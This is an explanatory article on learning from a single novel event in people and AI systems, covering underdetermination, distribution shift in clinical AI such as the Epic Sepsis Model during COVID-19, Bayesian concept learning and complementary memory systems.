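# Learning from a single novel event, in people and in AI, and what it means for using AI in emerging crises

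## What it means to learn from one event

One-shot learning means learning something usable from a single example or event. For example, a child burns a hand on a stove and then keeps away from stoves, or a town floods once and moves its power station uphill. Most learning is slower and depends on repetition, and most machine learning needs a very large amount of it. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how well people learn from one event, and about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the same. The disagreement matters most in a new kind of crisis, when officials, doctors or engineers have to act on a handful of cases and may be getting advice from an AI system.

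### One event, many lessons

Weaver (2015) gives an everyday example in *How One-Shot Learning Unfolds in the Brain*. A diner orders oysters for the first time, then the usual plate of chicken, and that evening has an upset stomach and hives. Because the diner has eaten chicken many times without trouble, they conclude from this one experience that the oysters were to blame.

That is a sensible conclusion, but what happened that evening doesn't prove it. Oysters may make this person ill, but it could also be that only this batch was bad, all shellfish would have the same effect, the kitchen was dirty, the chicken was undercooked, or the diner caught a virus on the bus that morning. Each explanation fits what happened, but the diner should respond to them differently. If oysters are the cause, the diner should stop eating them. If only this batch was bad, the diner can still eat oysters at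 a better restaurant. If all shellfish have the same effect, the diner should avoid prawns too, despite perhaps never having tasted them. If the cause was a virus, the diner has no reason to eat differently.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the available evidence doesn't settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, because they would have cost $12. But if the shopper bought some of each fruit, there are still four possible combinations, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples, and we can't work out from the total which one it was.

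Checking the lesson later is also hard. Suppose the diner tries oysters again and stays well. The oyster theory may be false, or it may be true but these oysters came from cleaner water or the portion was too small to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this the holist form of the problem. Nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction leaves open which belief to drop. The fruit basket example, where several rival answers fit the same facts, illustrates the contrastive form.

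More examples don't fully solve the problem either. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit all the data equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the first emerald discovered after that date. Hardly anyone takes the grue prediction seriously, yet in some crises a pattern that had always held does change.

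People do quickly pick a lesson, though. Lee, O'Doherty and Shimojo reproduced something like the oyster dinner in a laboratory for *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* (2015), the study behind Weaver's article. Forty-seven adults watched short sequences of pictures, each followed by a gain or loss of money. After each round of five sequences, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely each picture was to have caused an outcome. In each round, one picture and one outcome appeared only once. When the rare picture and the rare outcome fell in the same sequence, most participants rated the rare picture as the most likely cause, although familiar pictures had also come before that outcome. The effect disappeared when the rare picture came with the ordinary outcome. It made no difference how far apart the rare picture and the outcome were.

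So past experience helps people select among possible causes. Participants had already seen the familiar pictures followed by something else, much as earlier chicken dinners had been safe. But those dinners are only weak evidence about tonight's chicken, and no evidence about whether to avoid oysters, shellfish or the restaurant. The experiment also gave participants a short list of possible causes, which people don't have in real events. Lee and colleagues propose that uncertainty about causes triggers the fast learning, but this doesn't explain how a learner arrives at a manageable list of causes.

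### Terms for people and for machines

The term "one-shot learning" doesn't imply that the lesson is right. Lee and colleagues include jumping to conclusions and blaming the wrong cause among the things people do after a single exposure. A diner who gets sick from oysters but blames the chicken, and stops eating it, has still learned from one event.

Generalisation is applying what was learned in one case to cases that differ from it. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), a review comparing the two, distinguishes three processes called generalisation. The dinner can illustrate all three. Abstraction is forming a general rule, such as "oysters make me ill", from concrete cases. Extension is applying the rule more widely, say to mussels. Analogy is adapting the rule to a different setting. For example, a patient who develops a rash while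 taking one new medicine and three old ones may suspect the new one.

Transfer, a related term from psychology, means using knowledge from one task or field in another. It is near when the two look alike, as oysters and mussels do, and far when they do not. An engineer who applies the diner's reasoning to a power cut, by asking what was new on the grid that day, is making a far transfer. The difference between near and far is a matter of degree, and people who disagree about whether transfer happened are sometimes disagreeing about how different the two tasks or fields are.

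A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the network has lastingly learned. The training distribution is the range of cases from which developers drew the training data, including how often each kind of case occurs. If one patient in a thousand in the hospital records had pneumonia, that rarity is part of the distribution, and so is the look of the X-rays.

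A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, can also use facts or examples that a person puts in its current input. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. For example, a doctor might describe the first known patient with a strange illness and ask the model about a second. If the answer draws on the first patient, the model has used a single case. But the next conversation starts without that information unless someone stores it and supplies it again. Part of the dispute about machines is whether this counts as learning in the same sense as the diner's.

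### Three ways the world can move away from the data

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a failure of the usual assumption that training cases and later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Without that assumption, the standard statistical guarantees no longer hold.

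Here x stands for the inputs, such as a patient's symptoms, and y for the outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease. Any of three probabilities can change: P(x), how common each set of symptoms is; P(y), how common the disease is; and P(y | x), the chance of disease in a patient with those symptoms.

**The inputs change.** This is covariate shift: P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A crisis can cause it in a hospital within days. Many American hospitals use a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to three weeks after. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals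 had cancelled elective surgery, the number of patients had fallen by 35%, and those who remained were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. The mix of patients had changed, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from the study whether its scores still meant what they had before.

A model can fail in a crisis even if the relation between x and y stays the same. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) point out in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a model fitted to limited data may learn a simple rule that works where training cases were plentiful but fails where they were scarce. A crisis can make most patients resemble the scarce cases.

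**In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes**, but the way each outcome shows itself, P(x | y), does not. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives the example of an outbreak of dengue, a viral infection carried by mosquitoes. More patients have dengue, but it produces the same symptoms as before.

The effect on a diagnosis can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern of symptoms appears in 80% of patients with dengue and 10% of those without it. If 1% of patients have dengue, someone with the pattern has about a 7.5% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with dengue to 20%, someone with the same pattern has about a 67% chance. A program that still assumes 1% will send home people who should be treated.

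This kind of shift can be corrected, sometimes without any newly confirmed diagnoses. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a way to estimate how common each disease has become from the program's output. In the dengue example, the percentage of patients with the pattern should be 10 plus 0.7 for every percentage point of dengue prevalence. If 24% of this week's patients show it, prevalence must be (24 − 10) / 0.7, or 20%. The method does the same for many diseases at once, using the program's known error rates. It works only if each disease looks as it did in training and the training data contain examples of every disease now present, so a new virus violates the second requirement.

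**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays with patchy, hazy areas called ground-glass opacity. Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled certain patterns of it bacterial pneumonia. Afterwards, the same patterns might mean COVID-19. This shift can happen without any change in the images, so a monitor that checks only the images can miss it, and someone has to find out which disease the patients actually have.

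Real crises mix these shifts, and incoming data alone will not separate them. In the clinic example, the share of patients with the dengue pattern jumped from about 11% to 24%. If dengue has spread, each of those patients has a 67% chance of having it. If people with those symptoms have merely become more willing to visit the clinic, the chance is still 7.5%. The oyster example had the same problem, and having a hospital's worth of data instead of one dinner does not solve it. Lipton and colleagues say that correcting for a shift is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

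### Senses of "unprecedented"

People call all sorts of events unprecedented, and they mean at least four different things.

An event may be new only to the person or system facing it. A nurse may be working through a first dengue outbreak, or a program trained in one country may have no data on a disease that is routine in another. Somebody else has the experience, so the remedy is to find it and pass it on. An event may also combine familiar events in a new way. When a hurricane strikes during an epidemic, the standard advice to gather in shelters conflicts with the standard advice to keep apart. Planners know each part well but lack a case of the two together, and the trouble comes from how they interact.

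Other events are more extreme than any on record, such as a river rising a metre above its highest measured level. The known pattern may continue past the end of the data, but only until the water reaches the top of a levee. Another ten centimetres then floods land that the previous hundred left dry. Finally, an event may have a new cause, such as a virus unknown to medicine that starts to infect people. Old records can then mislead, because they connect familiar signs to familiar causes.

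One crisis can be unprecedented in some of these senses and ordinary in others. The virus behind COVID-19 was new, but respiratory epidemics, quarantine and crowded hospitals were familiar. A doctor or a program could have a great deal of information about these without having any about the virus.

The same caution applies to tests of AI systems. A newly written task can still be close to something in the training data. Suppose an examiner invents a disease, names an imaginary town and asks how to contain the outbreak. The names are new, but the standard response (isolate cases, trace contacts, protect the hospitals) appears in many textbooks, and a large language model may have trained on many of them. A good answer could then come from recall with the names changed, from near transfer, or from something more impressive, and the examiner cannot tell which from the answer alone. Ilievski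 and colleagues paraphrase an old principle of the field, that generalisation begins where memorisation ends. To find that point, an examiner has to know what the system trained on, and outsiders usually do not. The same doubt applies to human experts, since an epidemiologist facing a "new" outbreak may have worked on similar ones before.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous in practice. The hazy X-ray of 2020 looked like an old case and was a new one.

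### What an emerging crisis adds

An emerging crisis is a fast-developing, harmful situation in which people must make decisions before much data about it exists. A person unsure why one dinner made them ill can wait, ask a doctor and take an allergy test. In a crisis, the evidence needed to check a guess arrives late.

The sepsis alerts show how little time there can be to learn from a new event. In the week of the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% of patients were setting off alerts, the same as before. Over the next three weeks, that rose to 11%, 15% and then 21%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many alerts. Wong and colleagues published their count for the 24 hospitals much later, in November 2021.

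Silencing the warning system was risky because more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, but leaving it on meant interrupting overstretched staff. Wong and colleagues note that even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection.

The facts also change while people are deciding. Cancelling surgery in response to the epidemic changed the mix of patients the program was working on. A lesson that was accurate in the first week can be out of date by the time someone else applies it.

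### Six views

There are four views on how people learn from a single event. The first is that prior knowledge (what a learner already knows or assumes) rules out most of the possible lessons in advance, so one example is enough. The second is that a fast memory stores the event and makes it available later. The third is that people notice when a new situation has the same underlying structure as an old one and apply the old solution. The fourth is that people often learn the wrong lesson from one event, and are worse at learning this way than they think.

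One view of AI is that machine learning is limited by its training data and becomes unreliable outside it. The other is that large AI models already learn from single cases by using the information a person gives them.

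## The view that prior knowledge makes one example enough

On this view, people can learn from a single event because they consider only a few of the lessons that would fit it. A diner who gets sick after eating oysters starts with a short list of plausible causes, some more plausible than others, that leaves out the tablecloth and any rule that oysters are harmful only on certain days. Because the list is short, one dinner is enough to choose among the causes on it. These causes are general ideas, such as "shellfish" or "food that has gone off", so the lesson also covers meals the diner hasn't eaten yet.

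Psychologists can test this view. If it is right, people with different prior knowledge should draw different lessons from the same event, and someone who knows what a person already believes should be able to predict which lesson that person will draw.

### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for the simplest case, in which a person or animal knows the consequence of one thing and then meets another. His example was a bird that has eaten one earthworm and finds another that looks slightly different. Under the law, the chance that the bird treats the second worm like the first falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in psychological space. Researchers map this space from data such as similarity judgements, placing similar things close together. Each equal step in distance cuts the chance by roughly the same proportion, for example from 100%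 to 50%, then 25%. Experiments with people, pigeons and honeybees have produced curves of this shape.

Shepard explained the curve by the bird's uncertainty about how wide a range of worms is good to eat. Suppose worms differ only in darkness, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the first good worm scored 50. If the good range is 10 points wide and could lie anywhere that includes 50, a worm scoring 52 has an 80% chance of being inside it, a worm scoring 55 has a 50% chance, and a worm scoring 61 has none. For a range of known width, then, the chance falls in a straight line with distance from 50. But the range might also be 4 points wide, or 40, and averaging over narrow and wide ranges gives a curve that drops steeply at first and then levels off.

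The law works well for differences of degree, such as darkness or size, but less well for rules like "even number", where 51 is next to 50 yet isn't even.

### The number game

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* covers both kinds of case with the same mathematics. It uses a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees one or more numbers that the program accepts and judges which others it would accept.

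Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible rule, or hypothesis, h, after the player sees an example x:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / (the sum of P(x | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ on the list)

P(h), the prior, is how probable the player thought the rule was before seeing the example. P(x | h), the likelihood, is how probable the example would be if the rule were true. Tenenbaum assumes that the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. The likelihood is then 1 divided by how many numbers the rule allows, or zero if the rule excludes the example. He calls this the size principle. Of the rules that fit the example, those that allow fewer numbers get more support from it, because a rule that allows many could easily have produced a different example.

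Suppose the example is 16 and the player considers only three rules. The last two columns show how probable each rule is after the example, first for a player who began with equal priors and then for one with priors of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Rule | Numbers allowed | Likelihood of 16 | Equal priors | Priors of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two (2 to 64) | 6 | 1/6 | 85% | 56% |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 10% | 27% |
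| All numbers | 100 | 1/100 | 5% | 17% |

Both players saw the same number and reasoned correctly, so the difference between them comes entirely from their prior beliefs. That difference affects what they do next, because the first player thinks there is a 15% chance that the program will accept 10 and the second thinks there is a 44% chance.

Which rules are on the list matters even more than how they are weighted. If the first player adds a fourth rule, "16 and nothing else", and again gives every rule an equal prior, the new rule ends up with a probability of 84%, because it allows only one number. The player would then learn nothing about any other number. The size principle on its own always favours memorising the example, and only a low prior on such rules prevents this.

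In Tenenbaum's experiment, one example taught people less than the table suggests. Eight people rated 30 test numbers. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, rating 8 a little higher than 9 and 17 a little higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers close to that range. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) show the same pattern in 20 people.

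Tenenbaum's full model reproduces this because it includes 33 mathematical properties and 5,050 ranges of consecutive numbers, rather than just three rules, so after one example the probability is spread over many of them. Four examples concentrate it because the size principle multiplies a small rule's advantage each time. In the three-rule game, seeing four powers of two raises the probability of the powers-of-two rule from 56% to over 99.9%, even for the player who began by doubting it. The full model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for a version that simply picked the narrowest rule. The number game is therefore good evidence that prior knowledge lets people learn a rule from very few examples, although in this case they needed four.

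The assumption that examples are random may also be wrong outside the laboratory. Doctors usually notice a new disease through its worst cases. If the first ten patients are all in intensive care, that may be because nobody has tested anyone else. A doctor who treats them as a random sample will conclude that the disease is always severe.

### One Dalmatian, three Dalmatians

Learning a word is a more natural version of the game. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) opens with a child who sees a Dalmatian called Max run past and hears an adult say "dog". The word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals, Max alone, all spotted things or the front half of a dog. Earlier psychologists had suggested that children assume a noun refers to whole objects and to natural kinds. That assumption rules out the spotted things and the front half of a dog, but it leaves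 Dalmatian, dog, mammal and animal, and Max is an example of all four.

In three experiments, adults and children aged three and four learned invented words such as "fep" for animals, vehicles and vegetables. They saw one or three labelled objects, then picked out other objects they thought the word applied to from a larger set. According to Spencer, Perone and colleagues, people who had seen one Dalmatian applied the word to all sorts of dogs, while people who had seen three applied it only to Dalmatians. The children's choices after one example were less clear-cut than the adults'.

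The size principle predicts that more examples lead to a narrower lesson. Suppose one dog in ten is a Dalmatian. If "fep" means "dog", a speaker who picks three feps at random will pick three Dalmatians only once in a thousand times. Picking one Dalmatian is a much weaker coincidence, and a preference for everyday categories such as "dog" can outweigh it. In the third experiment, the children heard the label the same number of times whether they saw one object or three, and they still drew a narrower lesson from three. This is evidence against the idea that they were only building up an association between a sound and a sight.

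Spencer and colleagues accept the effect but attribute it to attention, memory and visual comparison. Seeing three nearly identical dogs makes their spots easy to notice, and people might narrow the word's meaning for that reason, without weighing any hypotheses. The Bayesian model can predict people's choices well even if this is how they make them.

Children can also keep what they learn from one exposure. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a 1978 experiment by Carey and Bartlett, in which an adult pointed to a blue tray and an olive-green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out that "chromium" was the olive colour, and about half of them remembered it some five weeks later. The adult's phrasing helped, because it left only one tray to choose.

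### Concepts as small programs

A short list of hypotheses seems too restrictive for things as varied as tools, dances or letters. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum addressed this problem with a computer model of handwritten characters. The model represents each character as a small program for drawing it, which sets the number of strokes, their shapes and where they join. Each run of the program varies the strokes slightly, as a person's hand does. From one image of an unfamiliar letter, the model infers a program that could have drawn it. It can then use that program to write new copies, or to recognise another copy by calculating how likely the program would be to produce it.

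A small set of parts can form many concepts. Ten kinds of stroke and five ways of joining them give 25,000 possible three-stroke characters (10 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 10), and the learner doesn't have to store them all in advance. The model had already learned about strokes and joins from other alphabets, so it only had to learn from the single example which parts this letter uses and how they fit together.

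If people also store a concept as a way of making things, they should be able to produce new members of a category after seeing one. *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* tested this with eight invented shapes. Seventeen people saw the shapes one at a time and drew 12 new objects in the same category as each, producing 1,632 drawings. These weren't just poor copies, because when 15 other people chose which of two pictures looked more like a copy of the original, they picked a deliberate copy over a new drawing 95% of the time. Another group sorted 320 of the drawings into the eight categories and got 86% right, against 12.5% by chance. They got 79% right even for the drawings that looked least like the originals.

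People drew straight-sided objects after seeing straight-sided examples and curved objects after seeing curved ones. They also tended to keep each example's most distinctive part. When the researchers swapped the distinctive parts of two shapes, the shapes seemed to swap categories.

This is strong evidence that people share assumptions about which features matter, and that they can apply them after seeing a single shape. But the shapes were invented and had no true categories, so a sorter was right if they agreed with the person who made the drawing. In a crisis, people with similar training may likewise agree about what the first case means and all be wrong.

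### When one example is safe

Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, asks which rules a learner can safely take from a single case. If "alice" becomes "ECILA", he asks, what does "bert" become? Most people would say "TREB", although "ECILA" would also fit if the rule were that every word becomes "ECILA". People already know the ideas "reverse" and "upper case", but an adult knows somewhere between 10,000 and 42,000 words, and it isn't obvious how people find the two relevant ideas so quickly.

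His answer depends on a rule's generality, g, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case satisfies it. He shows that the expected error after one example is at most 4.66 × g. In the number game, "powers of two" covers 6% of the numbers, so the expected error is at most 28%. "Even numbers" covers half of them, which gives a limit of 233%. The formula isn't useful for rules that cover more than about 21% of cases, because the limit then exceeds 100%. For a rule about letter sequences with a generality of about 0.0009, the expected accuracy is above 99.5%.

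Muggleton concludes that accurate learning from one example is possible if and only if the rule has low generality. The "if" follows from his formula, but the "only if" doesn't, because a high upper limit on error doesn't show that the error will be high. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when a rule rarely applies. A learner who memorised the one example and answered "no" to everything else would be wrong less often than g, the rule's generality, which is well within Muggleton's limit. Similarly, someone who always predicts that a rare disaster won't happen is usually right, but the predictions are unhelpful.

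His computer system, DeepLog, builds short logic programs from a library of 62 basic relations, trying specific programs before general ones. In one test, it was given a single escape route from one position on the top floor of a 16-storey building. It did more than memorise the route. It produced a plan that works from three positions on any floor, using steps such as "go west until something blocks the way" and "go down one floor". The plan works because every floor above the ground floor has the same layout. The library contained the right steps for that building, but the test didn't show whether DeepLog could plan around a staircase full of smoke.

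### Recognising a picture after one clear view

The clearest cases of learning from a single exposure come from vision. A Mooney image is a photograph reduced to patches of black and white. Most people can't make it out, even after several looks. Once they have seen the original photograph, they recognise the black-and-white version easily, and *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* notes that the effect can last for days, months or even a lifetime. In *Single-neuron encoding of rapidly learned visual information reshapes human perception*, Armendariz, Blumberg and colleagues (2025) tested 13 patients with epilepsy, whose recognition rose from 4% to 83% after an average of 1.8 short sessions in which they saw a photograph followed by its Mooney version.

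In these experiments, the single event creates the prior knowledge, which shapes what people see later. A study in *Nature Communications* in February 2026 examined what this knowledge consists of and where the brain holds it. NYU Langone Health, whose researchers led the study, reports that changing the size of an image did not affect the learning, but moving or rotating the image weakened it. The researchers concluded that the brain stores the visual pattern rather than a more abstract idea, such as the breed of a pictured dog. So the learning is fast and long-lasting, but it doesn't carry over well to cases that look different.

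The researchers then looked for a part of the brain with matching properties, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and electrodes inside patients' skulls. They settled on the high-level visual cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. According to NYU Langone Health's announcement, the study "pinpoints" this region. The abstract of the study's preprint, *Neural and Computational Mechanisms Underlying One-shot Perceptual Learning in Humans*, more cautiously calls it the "most likely neural substrate".

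In *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning*, Milne, Staeubli and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about the fMRI evidence. Researchers usually test whether brain activity in response to the Mooney image is more similar to the response to the photograph after learning than before. But participants always see the Mooney image, then the photograph, then the Mooney image again. Scanners drift and people move or get tired, so recordings made close together in time resemble each other even without learning. If the photograph falls closer in time to the second Mooney image than to the first, this resemblance can be mistaken for learning.

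Milne and colleagues scanned 16 people, four in each of four experimental designs. Some designs produced a strong "learning" effect in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. The same effect appeared in a region that handles touch, where there should have been no learning about the pictures. When the researchers corrected for timing, the effect disappeared from both regions, although the primary visual cortex still carried information about which image the person was seeing.

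The groups were small, but the result in the touch region is hard to explain as learning. It casts most doubt on earlier fMRI studies that found one clear view changing activity patterns in the primary visual cortex and across much of the brain. Milne and colleagues didn't examine the high-level visual cortex, so they haven't refuted the February study, but its fMRI evidence needs the same check. The behavioural results are unaffected because they don't depend on a scanner. Electrode recordings also avoid the noise peculiar to fMRI. Armendariz and colleagues used the activity of individual neurons to tell whether a patient was seeing a Mooney image before or after learning, with up to 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the "before" viewing always came first in these recordings too, so viewing order could explain some of the difference.

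### Where the prior knowledge comes from

None of these models explains how people get their list of hypotheses. Tenenbaum based his number rules partly on studies of which digits people find similar, and for a word-learning test he built the categories from the participants' own similarity judgements. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) estimates the priors from human data, then predicts people's judgements about numbers and sets. These predictions show that people behave as if they had such priors, but not how they acquired them.

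Shepard thought that evolution had shaped psychological space, which could explain why a bird expects similar worms to have similar effects. But number systems are too recent for evolution to explain why people find "multiples of ten" a natural rule and "multiples of ten except 20 and 70" a strange one, so much of the list must come from experience.

One objection is that what looks like one-shot learning may be the last step of a very long training run, similar to the pre-training that gives an AI model its general knowledge. A 40-year-old who has eaten three meals a day has had more than 40,000 meals, so the oyster dinner is hardly a single example. Consistent with this objection, the AI model in the *Nature Communications* study matched people at learning Mooney images from one view, but only after training on many other images.

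Smith and Karmazyn-Raz, in *Episodes of experience and generative intelligence*, reply that the structure of experience matters more than the amount. They describe a one-year-old who was given a toy elephant with cup-shaped felt shoes. He saw at once that they were shoes, and later took cups from a cupboard and put them on his own feet. They think he could do this because everyday experience comes in episodes organised like stories. When a parent dresses a child, the dog may steal a shoe and the child may find old cereal on the floor, but sock, shoe and foot keep recurring and tie the events together. Nobody labels the episode "shoes go on feet". From a detailed memory of one such episode, they argue, a child can draw several lessons and recall it when it is useful.

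This is a plausible account of how children learn more from fewer examples, but there is little evidence for it. Smith and Karmazyn-Raz themselves call their ideas "empirically and computationally underdetermined". The toddler also had his shoes put on day after day, so he had been through many episodes before he met the elephant.

A better reply is to accept that the preparation was long. The view claims only that a prepared learner can learn from one new event, and in a crisis people have to work with whatever preparation they have. Experience can't be the whole explanation either. As with "grue", past cases fit strange rules as well as simple ones, so learners need some preference for simple rules before they can learn anything from experience. This answers the objection but makes the view more modest. One example is enough only if the new event resembles the world in which the learner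 formed their expectations, whether the learner is a doctor or a machine.

### When the right answer is not on the list

A learner can't use Bayes' rule to reach the true hypothesis if it isn't on the learner's list of hypotheses. A hypothesis left off the list has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

More evidence can even make a learner more certain of a wrong rule. Suppose the hidden rule in the number game is "numbers from 10 to 20", and the player is considering only powers of two, even numbers and all numbers, with equal priors. The program accepts 16, 12, 18 and 14. Powers of two are now impossible, and the player is 94% sure that the rule is "even numbers". Then the program accepts 13. Only "all numbers" is left, so the player, who has applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step, becomes certain of it and wrongly expects the program to accept 87.

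One warning sign was that, if the rule had been "even numbers", the chance of four random examples all falling between 12 and 18 would have been about 1 in 24,000. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, so a player has to check separately whether any of them is good enough. That check isn't conclusive, because almost any four numbers look special in some way after the fact.

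A radiologist in early 2020 who considered only the known kinds of pneumonia could have had the same problem, becoming more confident in the wrong diagnosis with each similar hazy X-ray.

Building concepts from parts lets a learner consider more hypotheses. A planner who understands both hurricanes and epidemics can think through a hurricane during an epidemic without having seen one, much as the model of handwriting can represent a letter that is new to it. However, understanding a cause that works in an unfamiliar way may require a part that nobody has yet. People sometimes come up with one, but Bayes' rule only describes how to weigh hypotheses once somebody has thought of them.

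A careful learner can leave room for "something else". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor starts with a 2% chance that a patient has a disease that isn't on the doctor's list. The patient has symptoms that appear in 1% of people with the listed diseases, and the doctor guesses that they would appear in 20% of people with an unlisted one. The chance of an unlisted disease rises to 29%. The 20% is only a guess, because nobody can say what an unknown disease looks like, and the result doesn't show which treatment would work. But a 29% chance is still a good reason to isolate the patient and send a sample to a laboratory.

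## The view that a fast memory keeps the single event

Prior knowledge can narrow the lessons a diner draws from a bad dinner, but the diner also has to remember the dinner. On the second view, people can learn from one event because part of the brain records it straight away and can bring it back later. The record is an episodic memory, a memory of a particular event. The brain builds up general knowledge, such as what an oyster is, much more slowly.

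McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out the best-known version of this view in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They argue that the brain needs separate systems for fast and slow learning because no single system could do both well.

### The price of learning fast

A simple error-correction rule shows the first difficulty. V is the learner's estimate of how likely oysters are to make them ill. After each oyster dinner, r is 1 if they fell ill and 0 if they stayed well. The learner then updates the estimate:

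V ← V + α(r − V)

The part in brackets is the error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate, α, which is between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap the learner closes each time. This is the simplest form of the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists have used since 1972 to describe how animals learn by association.

Suppose V starts at 0 and the first oyster dinner makes the diner ill. V rises to 0.9 if α is 0.9, but only to 0.05 if α is 0.05. With the lower α, a second illness raises V to 0.0975. After n illnesses in a row, V is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, so a learner with an α of 0.05 needs 45 of them to reach 0.9.

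Fast learning makes the estimate less reliable when outcomes vary by chance. Suppose oysters make this diner ill one time in ten. With α at 0.9, V rises above 0.9 after every bad dinner and drops below 0.1 after the next good one, so it mostly reflects the last meal. With α at 0.05, an estimate of 0.1 moves to 0.145 after a bad dinner or 0.095 after a good one. In the long run, the slow estimate is as reliable as a plain average of 39 dinners, and the fast one is about as reliable as an average of 1.2.

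McClelland and colleagues apply the same reasoning to connections between neurons. Each experience is one sample from a varied world, so connections must change a little at a time to capture what many experiences have in common.

### Overwriting

The second difficulty is that a network stores many facts in the same weights, so changing the weights to fit a new fact can damage old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this problem, called catastrophic interference, with lists of word pairs. The first list paired "locomotive" with "dishtowel", and the second paired it with "banana". People who have mastered a second list like this can still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second.

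McClelland and colleagues found a similar problem with more meaningful facts. They trained a small network on statements about plants and animals, such as "a robin can fly", and then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly, but it also began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. The network learned about penguins much more slowly when they mixed the new facts in with the old ones, but it forgot almost nothing. The learning rate was the same both times, so the damage came from training on the penguin facts alone.

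Giving every fact its own separate set of connections would prevent the damage, but the network would lose its ability to generalise. After McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network what kind of thing a sparrow is, again mixed in with the old facts, it also answered correctly that a sparrow can fly. It could do this because its internal pattern for "sparrow" had come to overlap with those for "robin" and "canary", but such overlap also allows new learning to overwrite old facts.

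### Two memories and a way to connect them

*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updated the theory and illustrated it with an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal can't wait for dozens of encounters before it learns to avoid the place, but it also shouldn't overwrite everything it knows about harmless animals.

According to the theory, the meeting first produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, where connections change only slightly. A compressed version of the pattern travels to the hippocampus, a small structure deep inside each side of the brain, where connections change a lot right away. The hippocampus gives each event its own pattern, even when two events are similar. Suppose one event has the features tree, water and rock, and another has water, rock and lion, so they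 share two of their three features. If each neuron responds only to a particular pair of features, each event activates three neurons. Only the water-and-rock neuron responds to both events, so the overlap falls from two thirds to one third.

When the animal later sees the watering hole, that part of the pattern reactivates the rest, including the lion. The hippocampus also replays the event during rest and sleep, mixed with other memories. Each replay changes the neocortex a little, as the penguin facts did when mixed with others. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

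Much of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described HM, a patient who had lost large parts of the hippocampus and nearby areas on both sides of the brain in an operation. Afterward he could hardly form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but he kept older ones and his intelligence. Patients like him can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

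Animal experiments show that memories move out of the hippocampus. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance, while rats that had the same damage later did much better. If the brain simply kept one short-lived copy and one lasting copy from the start, an older memory would not survive the damage better than a new one.

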